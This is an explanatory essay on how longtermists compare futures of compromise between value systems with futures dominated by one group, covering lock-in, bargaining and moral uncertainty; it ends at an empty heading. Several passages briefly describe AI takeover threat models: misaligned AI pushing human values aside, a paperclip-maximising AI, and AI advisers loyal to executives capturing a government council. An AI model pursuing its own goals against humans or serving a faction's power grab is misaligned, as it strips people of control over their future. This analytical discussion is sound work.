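# How to compare a long-run future of compromise between value systems with one ruled by a single group's values

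## The two kinds of future being compared

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that effects on the far future matter greatly to what people ought to do now. Some of the longtermist literature ranks possible long-run futures, and it often compares a future of compromise with a future of domination. In a future of compromise, several groups with different values each keep a share of power or resources under terms that most of them accept. In a future of domination, one person or a small group decides how to use resources according to its own values, whatever everyone else wants. A league of self-governing worlds is clearly a compromise and rule by an immortal dictator is clearly domination, but the cases in between are harder to classify.

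People are interested in ranking the two futures because they believe that whichever one comes about could be vast and permanent. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. Reaching them may take little energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) uses a lower figure of about 10 billion reachable galaxies, and calculates that sending a one-kilogram probe to each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives out in a minute. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that a star system is probably easier to defend than to attack, partly because a defender could surround it with dust that would destroy anything arriving at such speeds. If so, whoever holds a star system first can keep it.

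Lock-in occurs when values or institutions become fixed for a very long time and are almost impossible to reverse. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions built on artificial general intelligence could preserve a chosen set of values and pursue it competently for millions of years, plausibly trillions. They define a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run fate is no longer uncertain, a definition MacAskill adopts as the best available. It covers rulers who could change course at any time but never will, a case that definitions based on impossibility miss. MacAskill estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

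Not everyone finds the case for lock-in solid. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote an influential series on his blog Cold Takes about why this century may be the most important one, later listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Goldstein and Salib's paper *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) objects on economic grounds that the first owners of resources need not keep them. Rockefeller and Carnegie took huge early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. Trade moves resources to the people who value them most, hoarding encourages people to find substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. The analogy is weaker at the scale in question, because nobody can invent a substitute for nearly all the matter and energy within reach,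 and a dominant group would have no government above it to break up its monopoly. MacAskill grants that owners of star systems might sell them or give them away, and claims only that the final pattern would depend heavily on the first. That is enough for a longtermist, because with so much at stake, even a moderate chance that early arrangements last makes it worth knowing which arrangement is better.

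### Value systems, powerholders and the value of a future

A value system is a set of views about what makes outcomes good that a person or group uses to decide what to use resources for. A religion, a utilitarian theory, or a devotion to wild nature can be a value system. A powerholder is a person whose values have real influence on how long-run resources are used. The term "powerholder" comes from *The value of moral diversity*, an April 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

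The word "real" matters in that definition because people can keep their offices and votes after losing the power that once went with them. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an invented example. The US government places all American AI development under a nine-member council. One company has only three of the seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems loyal to company executives draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. The council still exists and officials still sit on it, but the executives hold the real power.

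Value systems differ in how much value they place on additional resources. On linear values, doubling the resources doubles the value, without limit, provided they are used well. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. On such a view, if 20 billion galaxies are available, a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value it could have. On bounded values, a limited amount of resources is enough to achieve almost all the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, living on Earth or beyond it as they choose, with nature restored and war gone. Many people would regard that as close to ideal, and would not think it a tragedy if the other galaxies stayed empty.

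A view that puts a ceiling on value is not necessarily bounded in this practical sense. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which is enormous and may hold many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is nearly straight, so the view behaves like a linear one. A modest amount of resources is enough only if the ceiling applies to what humanity adds and is low. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such views face serious theoretical problems, but these views still matter here because a great many of the people who would have to agree to any compromise may hold something like them.

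Saying that one future is "half as good" as another requires a scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse define theirs using gambles. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means roughly the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

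On a linear view, the common-sense utopia scores barely above 0 because the alternative is so much larger, not because life there is bad. The scale doesn't fit every moral outlook, since on some of them certain pairs of futures cannot be compared at all. Where it does fit, expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Each value system produces its own scores, so the same future may be worth 0.99 to one group and 0.1 to another.

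### Three questions that often run together

People discussing these futures tend to conflate the questions of how many people hold power, how many value systems survive, and whether there is one central authority. The answers to these three questions are often correlated, but any combination is possible.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom counts both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible singletons, and he stresses that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does today. He would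 also count a world without a government if all advanced cultures came to share fundamentally the same values, or if everyone followed one self-enforcing moral code strict enough to coordinate the whole world's behaviour.

A world government can protect many value systems. Its constitution might guarantee each of them a territory, and its monopoly of force might be the only thing that stops stronger groups from taking over weaker ones. A galaxy of rival states could just as well share a single value system, as the Catholic kingdoms of medieval Europe shared a creed while fighting one another for centuries.

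| Arrangement | People with a real say | Value systems that survive | One central authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World republic with protected minorities | Billions | Many | Yes |
| World dictatorship | One | One, plus whatever the ruler tolerates | Yes |
| Rival states with a common creed | Many | One | No |
| A few magnates of different faiths who divide up space | A handful | Several | No |
| Electorate designed to share its founder's views | Billions on paper | One | Yes |

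The scenario in the last row is more plausible than it looks. MacAskill points out that most future beings may be designed, so a regime could choose its citizens' preferences in advance and would not need to watch or punish them. This would still be domination, even if a count of voters made it look highly democratic, because the founder settled the question before the voters existed. If people instead argued for a thousand years and freely came to agree, only one value system would be left, but nobody would have overridden anybody. That future is neither compromise nor domination, so the comparison doesn't apply to it.

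The magnates show that the number of powerholders is only a rough guide to the number of value systems. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrower set of people in power means a narrower set of values represented in the future. This is hard to dispute as a tendency, but ten people from ten traditions may hold more varied values than a million people from one.

Bostrom lists problems that a singleton could solve and many independent powers perhaps could not: arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up the resources being contested, a single state or elite seizing nearly everything, and evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes. These are reasons to want a central authority, but not reasons for it to serve one group's values, since a federation with enough power would solve the same problems. Someone who defends domination by pointing to arms races must also show that no authority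 that includes many value systems could stop them.

Bostrom's main worry about singletons is that if one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. There is no better-run neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. This applies to a badly designed world federation as well as to a tyrant, although Bostrom adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce the danger. Jess Riedel's definition of lock-in, as *What is lock-in* reports it, requires both an AGI singleton and values that do not change over time, so a world government whose citizens keep changing their minds is a singleton without lock-in.

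### Forms of compromise and forms of domination

The simplest compromise divides territory, so that each group gets a region and does as it likes there. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that people with everyday moral views turn the Milky Way into their common-sense utopia while a smaller group of total utilitarians takes all the other accessible galaxies, and both get nearly everything they wanted. This works well for people who care about what they have, but badly for people who care about what others do in their own regions. Someone who objects to suffering wherever it occurs gains little from having a galaxy if the neighbours torture people in theirs.

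Groups may also start with claims to resources and trade them. They can differ in which resources they want (rocky planets in the habitable zone, or the most beautiful stretches of the cosmos), whether they want them near home, how soon they want them, and how much risk they will accept. Much of the bargaining would probably happen before anyone had settled anywhere, so groups would be trading options and claims on places nobody had reached. The result depends a good deal on who held what at the start.

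A federation adds common rules. Goldstein and Salib sketch a far future with a vast hierarchy of levels, where rules that cover wider areas are weaker. Some planets govern themselves almost without outside input, and large parts of space accept only the ground rules needed for peaceful relations. A federation can also include exit rights, which let members leave if they dislike the terms. These rights may give very little protection if every star already has an owner, because members who want to leave may have nowhere to go.

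Finally, in a liberal democracy, the value systems share one set of institutions and compete within them. Goldstein and Salib have in mind markets and democratic government, which for them includes elections and structural safeguards such as the separation of powers. More specifically, these institutions include rights of property, contract, speech and voting. A minority's safety depends on how strong these safeguards are.

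Defenders of domination usually picture a benevolent ruler, whose subjects might be rich, healthy and content. 80,000 Hours allows that power might fall to a benevolent dictator or an "enlightened caste", but still thinks the future could be much less good than it might have been. Such rule is domination because the subjects' values count only as long as the ruler chooses to count them. If the ruler irrevocably signs over shares of the resources to others, the future becomes a compromise.

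A uniform faction may have millions of members who all hold power and share a single creed. A single state or company that controls everything is harder to classify, because the people in it may hold different values. Suppose a democracy whose citizens hold many faiths and philosophies came to rule the rest of the world without giving it a vote. Its citizens would be compromising with each other while dominating everyone else. How this future compares with a broader compromise depends on how much of the world's moral variety is found among those citizens.

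For this comparison, a majority that bans what minorities value also counts as domination. A strict reading of the definition would exclude it, because a majority is not a small group, but the minority has no more say over the one thing it cares about than it would have under a tyrant. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the present-day example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries outlaw. Some people value these drugs highly, but the majority does not much value them. On a larger scale, a majority might ban creating digital minds or settling other galaxies. A liberal democracy can therefore fall on either side of the comparison, depending on what its majority is free to prohibit.

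### Ranking outcomes and ranking institutions

Karnofsky made an early attempt at a ranking in 2021. The list in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* runs from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI, in which AI systems with objectives of their own expand through space and push human values aside.
2. "Adversarial technological maturity", in which countries or coalitions with very advanced technology race to outgrow each other, or go to war.
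3. Negotiation and governance, in which countries agree limits beforehand. Each country, or each person, might for instance have the right to create a certain number of digital people within a certain region of space.
4. Reflection, in which the world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people work out what they want, ideally arriving at the fairest compromise available between different perspectives.

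Compromise appears in both of the better entries. Domination appears in the second entry on the list, where Karnofsky gives permanent control by a single digital person, or that person's copies, as one of the bad states a race could end in. The ranking therefore favours compromise, but it does not settle much, because it orders ways of reaching a future more than the futures themselves, and it groups domination with the arms race and the war that might produce it. A single ruler who came to power peacefully has no obvious place on the list. Karnofsky says the order is not absolute, because a race won by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI. He also notes that some negotiated settlements are much more just than others.

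Goldstein and Salib distinguish two questions about the far future. The first is which outcomes would be best, including what values should prevail and who should have which resources. The second is which institutions are most likely to steer towards good outcomes. They think longtermists have focused too much on the first question and too little on the second, which their own paper takes up. Clear answers about ideal outcomes are hard to find, and they hope that economics and political science offer more guidance on institutions.

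The two kinds of judgement can conflict. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a ruler with the right values would produce a future worth 1, a ruler with any other values would produce one worth 0.05, and a compromise would reliably produce one worth 0.3. The best of these outcomes comes from domination. But if only one ruler in ten would have the right values, domination has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, about half that of compromise. Domination has the higher expected value only if the chance of right values is above roughly 26%. A person can therefore believe that the ideal future would be ruled by a single set of values and still oppose every institution that would put one set in charge.

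Even a full account of a future's outcomes and institutions would leave out how that future came about. MacAskill acknowledges that *Better Futures* does not discuss whether a truly great future has to come about by a just or legitimate process. A future that scores well on the scale from 0 to 1 may have begun with a coup, and many people would count that against it whatever its score.

### Three groups and a hundred units

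A small example for comparing the two futures is a world with three groups of people and 100 units of resources, a few nearby and most far away.

| Group | Share of power | What its members want | Type of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Good lives close to home, for which 1 nearby unit is enough | Bounded |
| B | 30% | As many flourishing minds as possible, anywhere | Linear |
| C | 10% | As many places of worship as possible, anywhere | Linear |

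A group's share of power is the strength of its claim before any bargaining, so a division in proportion to power would give A 60 units, B 30 and C 10. Group A is almost fully satisfied with one unit. For B, 40 units of flourishing minds are exactly twice as good as 20, and C values places of worship in the same way.

B would fill a unit with minds and build no sanctuaries, while C would cover it with sanctuaries, most of them empty. A mixture would give each group far less per unit than its own preferred use. Two value systems are resource-compatible when the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom, who might agree on a society of beings both very blissful and very wise. A is compatible with both B and C because it leaves 99 units free. B and C are stipulated to be incompatible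 with each other, but they would have some common ground if C wanted living worshippers in every sanctuary.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such clashes between linear views to be common, since each view is likely to have one very particular best use for resources. Even similar views can clash. In their illustration, Annie and Bob both prize worship but serve different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob seem to have more in common, but either of them probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia, because no single act of worship can serve both deities. Groups A, B and C also resemble a toy model in *The value of moral diversity*, where "easygoers" bid up the price of nearby space and leave distant space cheap for two rarer kinds of powerholder. Unlike the comparison of A, B and C, that model assumes that one of the rarer kinds has the correct values.

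Compromise, in this example, means that the three groups agree on how to divide, trade or set common rules for all 100 units. Domination means that one group, or one member of it, controls all 100. The three possible dominations have little in common. B would fill the universe with minds, C would fill it with sanctuaries, and A might leave 99 units idle. A could also get its way without seizing anything, by using 60% of the vote to declare the distant units a permanent wilderness. B and C would then have only what A allowed them near home. If A doesn't want the distant units kept wild, it has a claim to 59 units that it hardly wants, and most of what B and C can hope to gain from a bargain would come from those units.

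## Choosing whose values do the judging

Groups A, B and C would each rank the possible futures differently. The table shows how each future scores, from 0 to 1, by each group's own values. The scores assume that a ruling group leaves nothing for the others, and that compromise means dividing the 100 units in proportion to power, with no trading afterwards.

| Judge | Own group rules | Another group rules | Compromise |
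|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Members of A gain nothing by ruling, because compromise already gives them the one nearby unit they want. Members of B and C would most like to rule, and compromise is their second choice. A member of C might even give up compromise for a chance to rule. They value a 10% chance of ruling alone as much as a guaranteed tenth of the resources, so they would prefer any higher chance to compromise.

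Each judge here uses the values they hold today. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a simple form of subjectivism like this, in which one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Each person then has their own ranking of outcomes, which is partly about themselves, because people care much more about avoiding their own starvation than about preventing starvation in general.

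### A judge who does not know their own group

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own place in society. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that people today are partly behind a real veil, since nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it.

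Suppose the judge has a 60% chance of belonging to A, 30% of belonging to B and 10% of belonging to C, and that under domination each group has those same chances of ruling. Compromise is worth (0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.70. Domination is worth (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.46. B and C each contribute the same amount to both sums, so the difference comes entirely from A, whose members are certain to get a value of 1 under compromise but have only a 60% chance of it under domination.

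Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that most people are like A about power, and would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of power over none. The expected number of lives is the same in both cases.

This result is fragile in two ways. First, if B or C set aside a single unit for A when ruling, domination would be worth 0.699, almost the same as compromise. Second, the veil hides which group the judge belongs to, but it doesn't settle how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's. If the judge knew that B would rule, and weighted B's scale a hundred times as heavily as the others because so many more lives are at stake, the judge would prefer B's rule to compromise by about 30 to 10.

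### Reflection and moral convergence

A judge could instead use the values they would hold after long reflection, or defer to an objectively correct morality, if there is one. Moral realists think there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone believes. MacAskill thinks realists and antirealists can usually translate between their standpoints. When a realist refers to the correct view, an antirealist can refer to the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

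If reflection led everyone to the same values, it would hardly matter who did the judging, or even who ruled. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence", in which most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. A global dictator could then do quite well, by working out what is valuable, coming to want it, and mostly succeeding in producing it. A compromise would also do well, because the parties would disagree about little. A surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed in something like this convergence.

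Convergence requires people who want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and who change course when they learn more. Forethought's essay uses the philosophers' term for this, wanting the good *de dicto*. Alice lacks this motivation if she wants to help the poor and believes that doing so is best, but would carry on after learning that something else was better.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, they expect the correct moral view to strike most people as weird or even alien. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong necessarily motivates a person, at least somewhat, to avoid it. In that case, people may prefer not to learn what is right, much as they dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong without being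 motivated to avoid it. People could then agree on the moral truth and ignore it, just as many people accept that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

If antirealism is true, morality is closer to what people already want, but nothing makes different people converge on the same answer. Even two people who both end up as classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare expecting shared human preferences to settle all this to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People also differ in how they would reflect: how much weight they would give to simplicity or to their first intuitions, and how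 far they would be willing to move from their present values. An antirealist could claim that there is one objectively correct way to reflect, but that is hard to reconcile with the doubts about objectivity that led them to antirealism.

The obvious evidence on the other side is that people already agree about a great deal, such as the value of health, wealth and autonomy. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them may not last once people have plenty of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president received a revelation after years of coercion by the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just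 as two walkers who set off from the same spot in any direction are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Moral progress, for example on slavery or the status of women, is better evidence. But people who hold modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Also, much of the progress happened because the victims could protest and organise, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

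The case is stronger against antirealists than against realists. The image of the walkers depends on nothing drawing them to one destination, which a realist would dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mostly assert rather than argue that the moral truth would seem alien, and they grant that convergence is more likely if realism is true. A particular dictator might still reflect well when most people would not, but their argument removes the reason to expect this of whoever happens to win.

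### Seizing power for one's own values

If other people will not come to share your values, a future they control may be worth very little to you. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this does not mean you should get as much power as you can. They compare what a life's work could achieve in two cases. In the first, beings with different preferences almost never converge. In the second, a reasonably large fraction of humans, aliens and AIs would converge with each other under good conditions.

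MacAskill and Moorhouse give less attention to a third possibility, that humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. Other versions replace humans with one's compatriots or fellow believers, and would support domination by a nation or a church. They think all versions have become less plausible. If reflection leads people to one very precise target, the cause is probably something in the world, such as much better arguments for the correct view, which would influence aliens and AIs too.

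In the no-convergence case, they suppose that you hold a billionth of all power and that the future is on course for one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all power. The fraction of value is larger than your share of power because you might influence the biggest decisions or trade with people who have other moral views. They also suppose that a lifetime of successful power-seeking would multiply your power by a hundred, which would raise the future's value to one millionth. In the broad-convergence case, they suppose an 80% chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe that destroys nearly all value, and a future worth 10% of its potential if humanity avoids it. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

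| Case and effort | Value before | Value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convergence: your power rises a hundredfold | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000099 |
| Broad convergence: chance of survival rises by 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.080001 | 0.000001 |
| Broad convergence: value given survival rises by 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.0800008 | 0.0000008 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a person who devotes their life to the problem can achieve more than the small improvements in the last two rows. If they are right, cooperative work achieves more when there is broad convergence than power-seeking does when there isn't.

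The figures leave out how likely each case is. Someone who thinks no convergence is ten times as likely as broad convergence would need to raise the chance of survival by about 1 in 10,000 to come out ahead. The result also depends on the 10% figure. MacAskill's estimate is now 5–10%, up from under 1% in an earlier book. At 1%, each improvement in survival would be worth a tenth as much as at 10%. The reply still holds after changes of this size if one person's work can make a difference of 1 in 10,000 or more, which is hard to show either way.

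Starting power makes a much bigger difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that the argument only works for someone who is "not already extremely powerful". Even if value only rises in proportion to power, a person who went from a thousandth of the world's power to a tenth would gain about 0.099. In the broad-convergence case, removing every remaining risk of catastrophe would add just 0.02, and matching the 0.099 gain would require raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to about 22%. So the calculation is a reason for people who could never rule the world not to seek power, but only a weak one for the few who might.

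They offer a second reason, which they call much more debatable. The table treats a value of 1 as equally important in both cases, but for MacAskill personally it isn't. If nobody converges, he expects his reflective preferences would be closer to contemporary common sense. With broad convergence, he thinks he would be more likely to care strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale, so the no-convergence case matters less to him. A member of C who wants sanctuaries whether or not anyone else could agree has no such reason to discount the no-convergence case.

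MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. Anyone who starts such a contest should expect someone with different values to win, unless they have an advantage unrelated to being right.

### A judge who is unsure which theory is right

Most people who think carefully about ethics are unsure which moral theory is correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares several ways of deciding under this uncertainty. The best-known is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each theory *i* gives an option *o* a score *v*ᵢ(*o*), and the judge has confidence *p*ᵢ in each theory. The judge picks the option with the highest sum of *p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ(*o*) across theories.

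Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She divides the other 60% among a view that counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, a view that counts both, and a view that forbids eating pork. The pie is best on the theory she finds most likely, while the linguine has the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. But on the views that count against a dish, eating it is far worse than missing a slightly nicer dinner, and no view counts strongly against the curry. They think that maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably lead her to the curry.

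This method needs a common scale for theories that may have none. For example, it is unclear how breaking an absolute rule against pork compares with a loss of welfare. The method can also be fanatical, meaning that a theory with enormous stakes can determine a judge's decisions even if the judge thinks it almost certainly false. Linear values create this danger when judges compare futures. If the judge counts lives, a 1% credence in B's view can easily outweigh a 99% credence in A's.

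The moral parliament is meant to avoid both problems. Bostrom (2009) introduced it publicly as a metaphor and admitted that it was somewhat under-determined. The judge imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the judge's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under that rule even a small party has some chance of passing an option the others dislike, so large parties have a reason to offer it something. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which prevents an option with little support from winning by chance. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry too.

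The two methods can rank compromise and domination differently. Suppose a judge is 60% confident in B's values and 40% confident in C's, and puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. Domination by B has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6. Dividing the universe 60:40 between B and C has an expected choiceworthiness of (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52, so by this measure the judge should choose domination by B.

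In the parliament, B's delegates expect a 60% chance of getting everything, which they value the same as a guaranteed 60% of the resources. C's delegates are likewise indifferent between a 40% chance and a 40% share. Any extra benefit from cooperation, however small, would make both sides prefer a deal, for instance if C came to want living worshippers in its sanctuaries. Without such a benefit they may not reach a deal, and B has the votes to take everything. Newberry and Ord are right that the parliament encourages compromise, but it does so only weakly when two linear views have nothing to offer each other.

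The parliament's preferences can also be circular. Three equally likely theories can rank three options so that the parliament prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Domination by B, domination by C and a federation could in principle form such a circle, and the winner would then depend on which pair the judge compared. Settling every decision in a single vote removes the inconsistency, but nobody could work out how that vote would go.

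### Extrapolating everyone's wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. The AI would take its direction from humankind as a whole, so its programmers would not have to write their own values into it. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In the sense that interests Yudkowsky, Fred wants box B. The AI would apply this idea to everyone by working out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree.

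Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world toward a specific result. Where it could not predict what people would decide, it would leave options open, and if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it would shut down safely.

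These rules would count heavily against domination. A universe full of B's minds is a very specific result, and C's determined 10% might be enough to block it. But the designers would still have to choose how to extrapolate, including the choices that MacAskill and Moorhouse list, such as how much to idealise people and in which direction. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, human values may not converge, and Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. If people do diverge, an AI that followed his rules would enforce a few shared prohibitions and leave most other things open, which would look a good deal like compromise.

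Yudkowsky has more confidence in human values than in those of an AI. He argues that value is fragile, so the future could lose nearly all its worth if a very powerful AI pursues goals that are even slightly wrong. The standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In *An even deeper atheism* (January 2024), Joe Carlsmith asks why the same argument doesn't apply between humans. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include one perfect experience repeated forever, and people living in simulations with no contact with reality, but some of Carlsmith's friends would endorse futures like these. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might each find the other's universe almost worthless. Carlsmith calls the claim that humans would converge enough to avoid this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

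Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would have each person trust only their present self, since even a good book might change their values. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do as an all-powerful dictator. People have always lived together without sharing exactly the same goals. They rely heavily on checks and balances, so they do not need to know what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power does not help someone whose values have no power behind them.

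Carlsmith's doubt is a reason to fear domination by other people, but in its strongest form it also weakens the case for compromise. If eight billion people each had a linear view incompatible with all the others, an equal division would give each person one eight-billionth of what they wanted, the same as they could expect from a lottery to choose a dictator. Compromise does better than the lottery only to the extent that people's values overlap, that some of those values are bounded, or that people can trade.

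### Changes that many standpoints favour

Bostrom and colleagues try to avoid choosing a judge. Their "vector field" approach looks for the direction in which policy should move from many different starting points, much as a wind map has an arrow at every location. For example, whatever weight *X* you now give to economic equality, the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a reason to change it to *f*(*X*). The method is useful only if *f* follows some pattern, rather than being a lookup table with an unrelated adjustment for every ideology.

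They also exclude advice that nobody would want everyone to follow. New circumstances might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would want both of them to put more emphasis on attacking. "Seize power for your own values" fails the same test, however attractive it looks from each standpoint.

One change that passes is epsilon-magnanimity, in which the powerful give away at least a tiny share of their resources (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity). If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, five per cent of output would pay every human being $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, whether the powerful give anything at all matters more than whether they give 1% or 10%. Many bounded values face only one common objection, their cost, and that would then be tiny. People who hold those values would welcome a guarantee of such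 giving, and a judge with a moral parliament might well vote for one.

Such a guarantee is compatible with either future. Bostrom and colleagues say that many actors with different values could provide it if each had some influence, and so could one extremely powerful actor who was slightly generous. They also recommend preventing unnecessary concentration of power, but they want some actor to be able to stabilise the world, perhaps by establishing a singleton, if coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically. A floor of one unit in a hundred would satisfy A completely but give B or C only 1% of what they want, so people with linear values would still have nearly all the units to argue over.

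## Calculating what division and trade are worth

Group C values a guaranteed tenth of the resources the same as a one-in-ten chance of getting them all, but other groups may not. Suppose *u*(*x*) is the value a group gets from a fraction *x* of all resources, on a scale where having nothing is worth 0 and having everything is worth 1. A guaranteed share *s* is then worth *u*(*s*), while a chance *s* of getting everything, and otherwise nothing, is worth *s* × 1 = *s*. A group therefore prefers the share if *u*(*s*) is larger than *s*, and the gamble if it is smaller.

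| Values | Half the resources for certain | A 50% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diminishing returns (value grows with the square root of resources) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Bounded (one unit in a hundred is enough) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Increasing returns (value grows with the square of resources) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The last row follows an example from Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Someone might believe that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. A brain made from half the matter within reach would then be only a quarter as valuable as one made from all of it, so this person would rather toss a coin for all the matter than take half. Tomasik thinks people like this are rare.

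### What tips the balance

A linear group values the share and the gamble equally, so a small loss or gain can decide between them. Fighting usually does some damage. Tomasik points out that two evenly matched bull seals competing for a hundred cows could take fifty each and avoid getting hurt. If a contest destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, the gamble's value to a linear group falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *d*), so any loss makes the share better. The person who wants one enormous brain would risk larger losses. At even odds, they would fight unless the contest destroyed more than about 29% of the resources.

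Overconfidence makes compromise harder. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects each side's chance of winning. Real rivals have to guess at those chances and have reasons to bluff. If two evenly matched linear groups each believe they have a 60% chance of winning, neither will accept half unless they expect the fight to destroy more than a sixth of the resources. A group may also hold out because it expects to grow. Tomasik, for example, wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals, a cause with few supporters so far, and would not settle early for small concessions. Holding out carries the same risk as turning down a buyer for a start-up. Groupon refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

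The parties can also do better than a plain division if they care about different things. In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to keep Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means losing most wild habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of a total victory worth 100, so each expects 50 from a fight. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and the ecologists might find the result 60% as good as total victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain. The figures are invented, but a similar deal works for any two groups whose most important concerns don't conflict.

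Stronger groups end up with more under such deals, which Tomasik accepts offends most people's sense of fairness, but they may improve less on what they could expect from fighting. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. With the trade-off Tomasik assumes, the ecologists' expected payoff rises from 80 to about 88 and the welfarists' from 20 to about 34. A faction that is nearly sure of winning gains little from a bargain, so a little distrust may be enough to make it fight.

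### Moral trade

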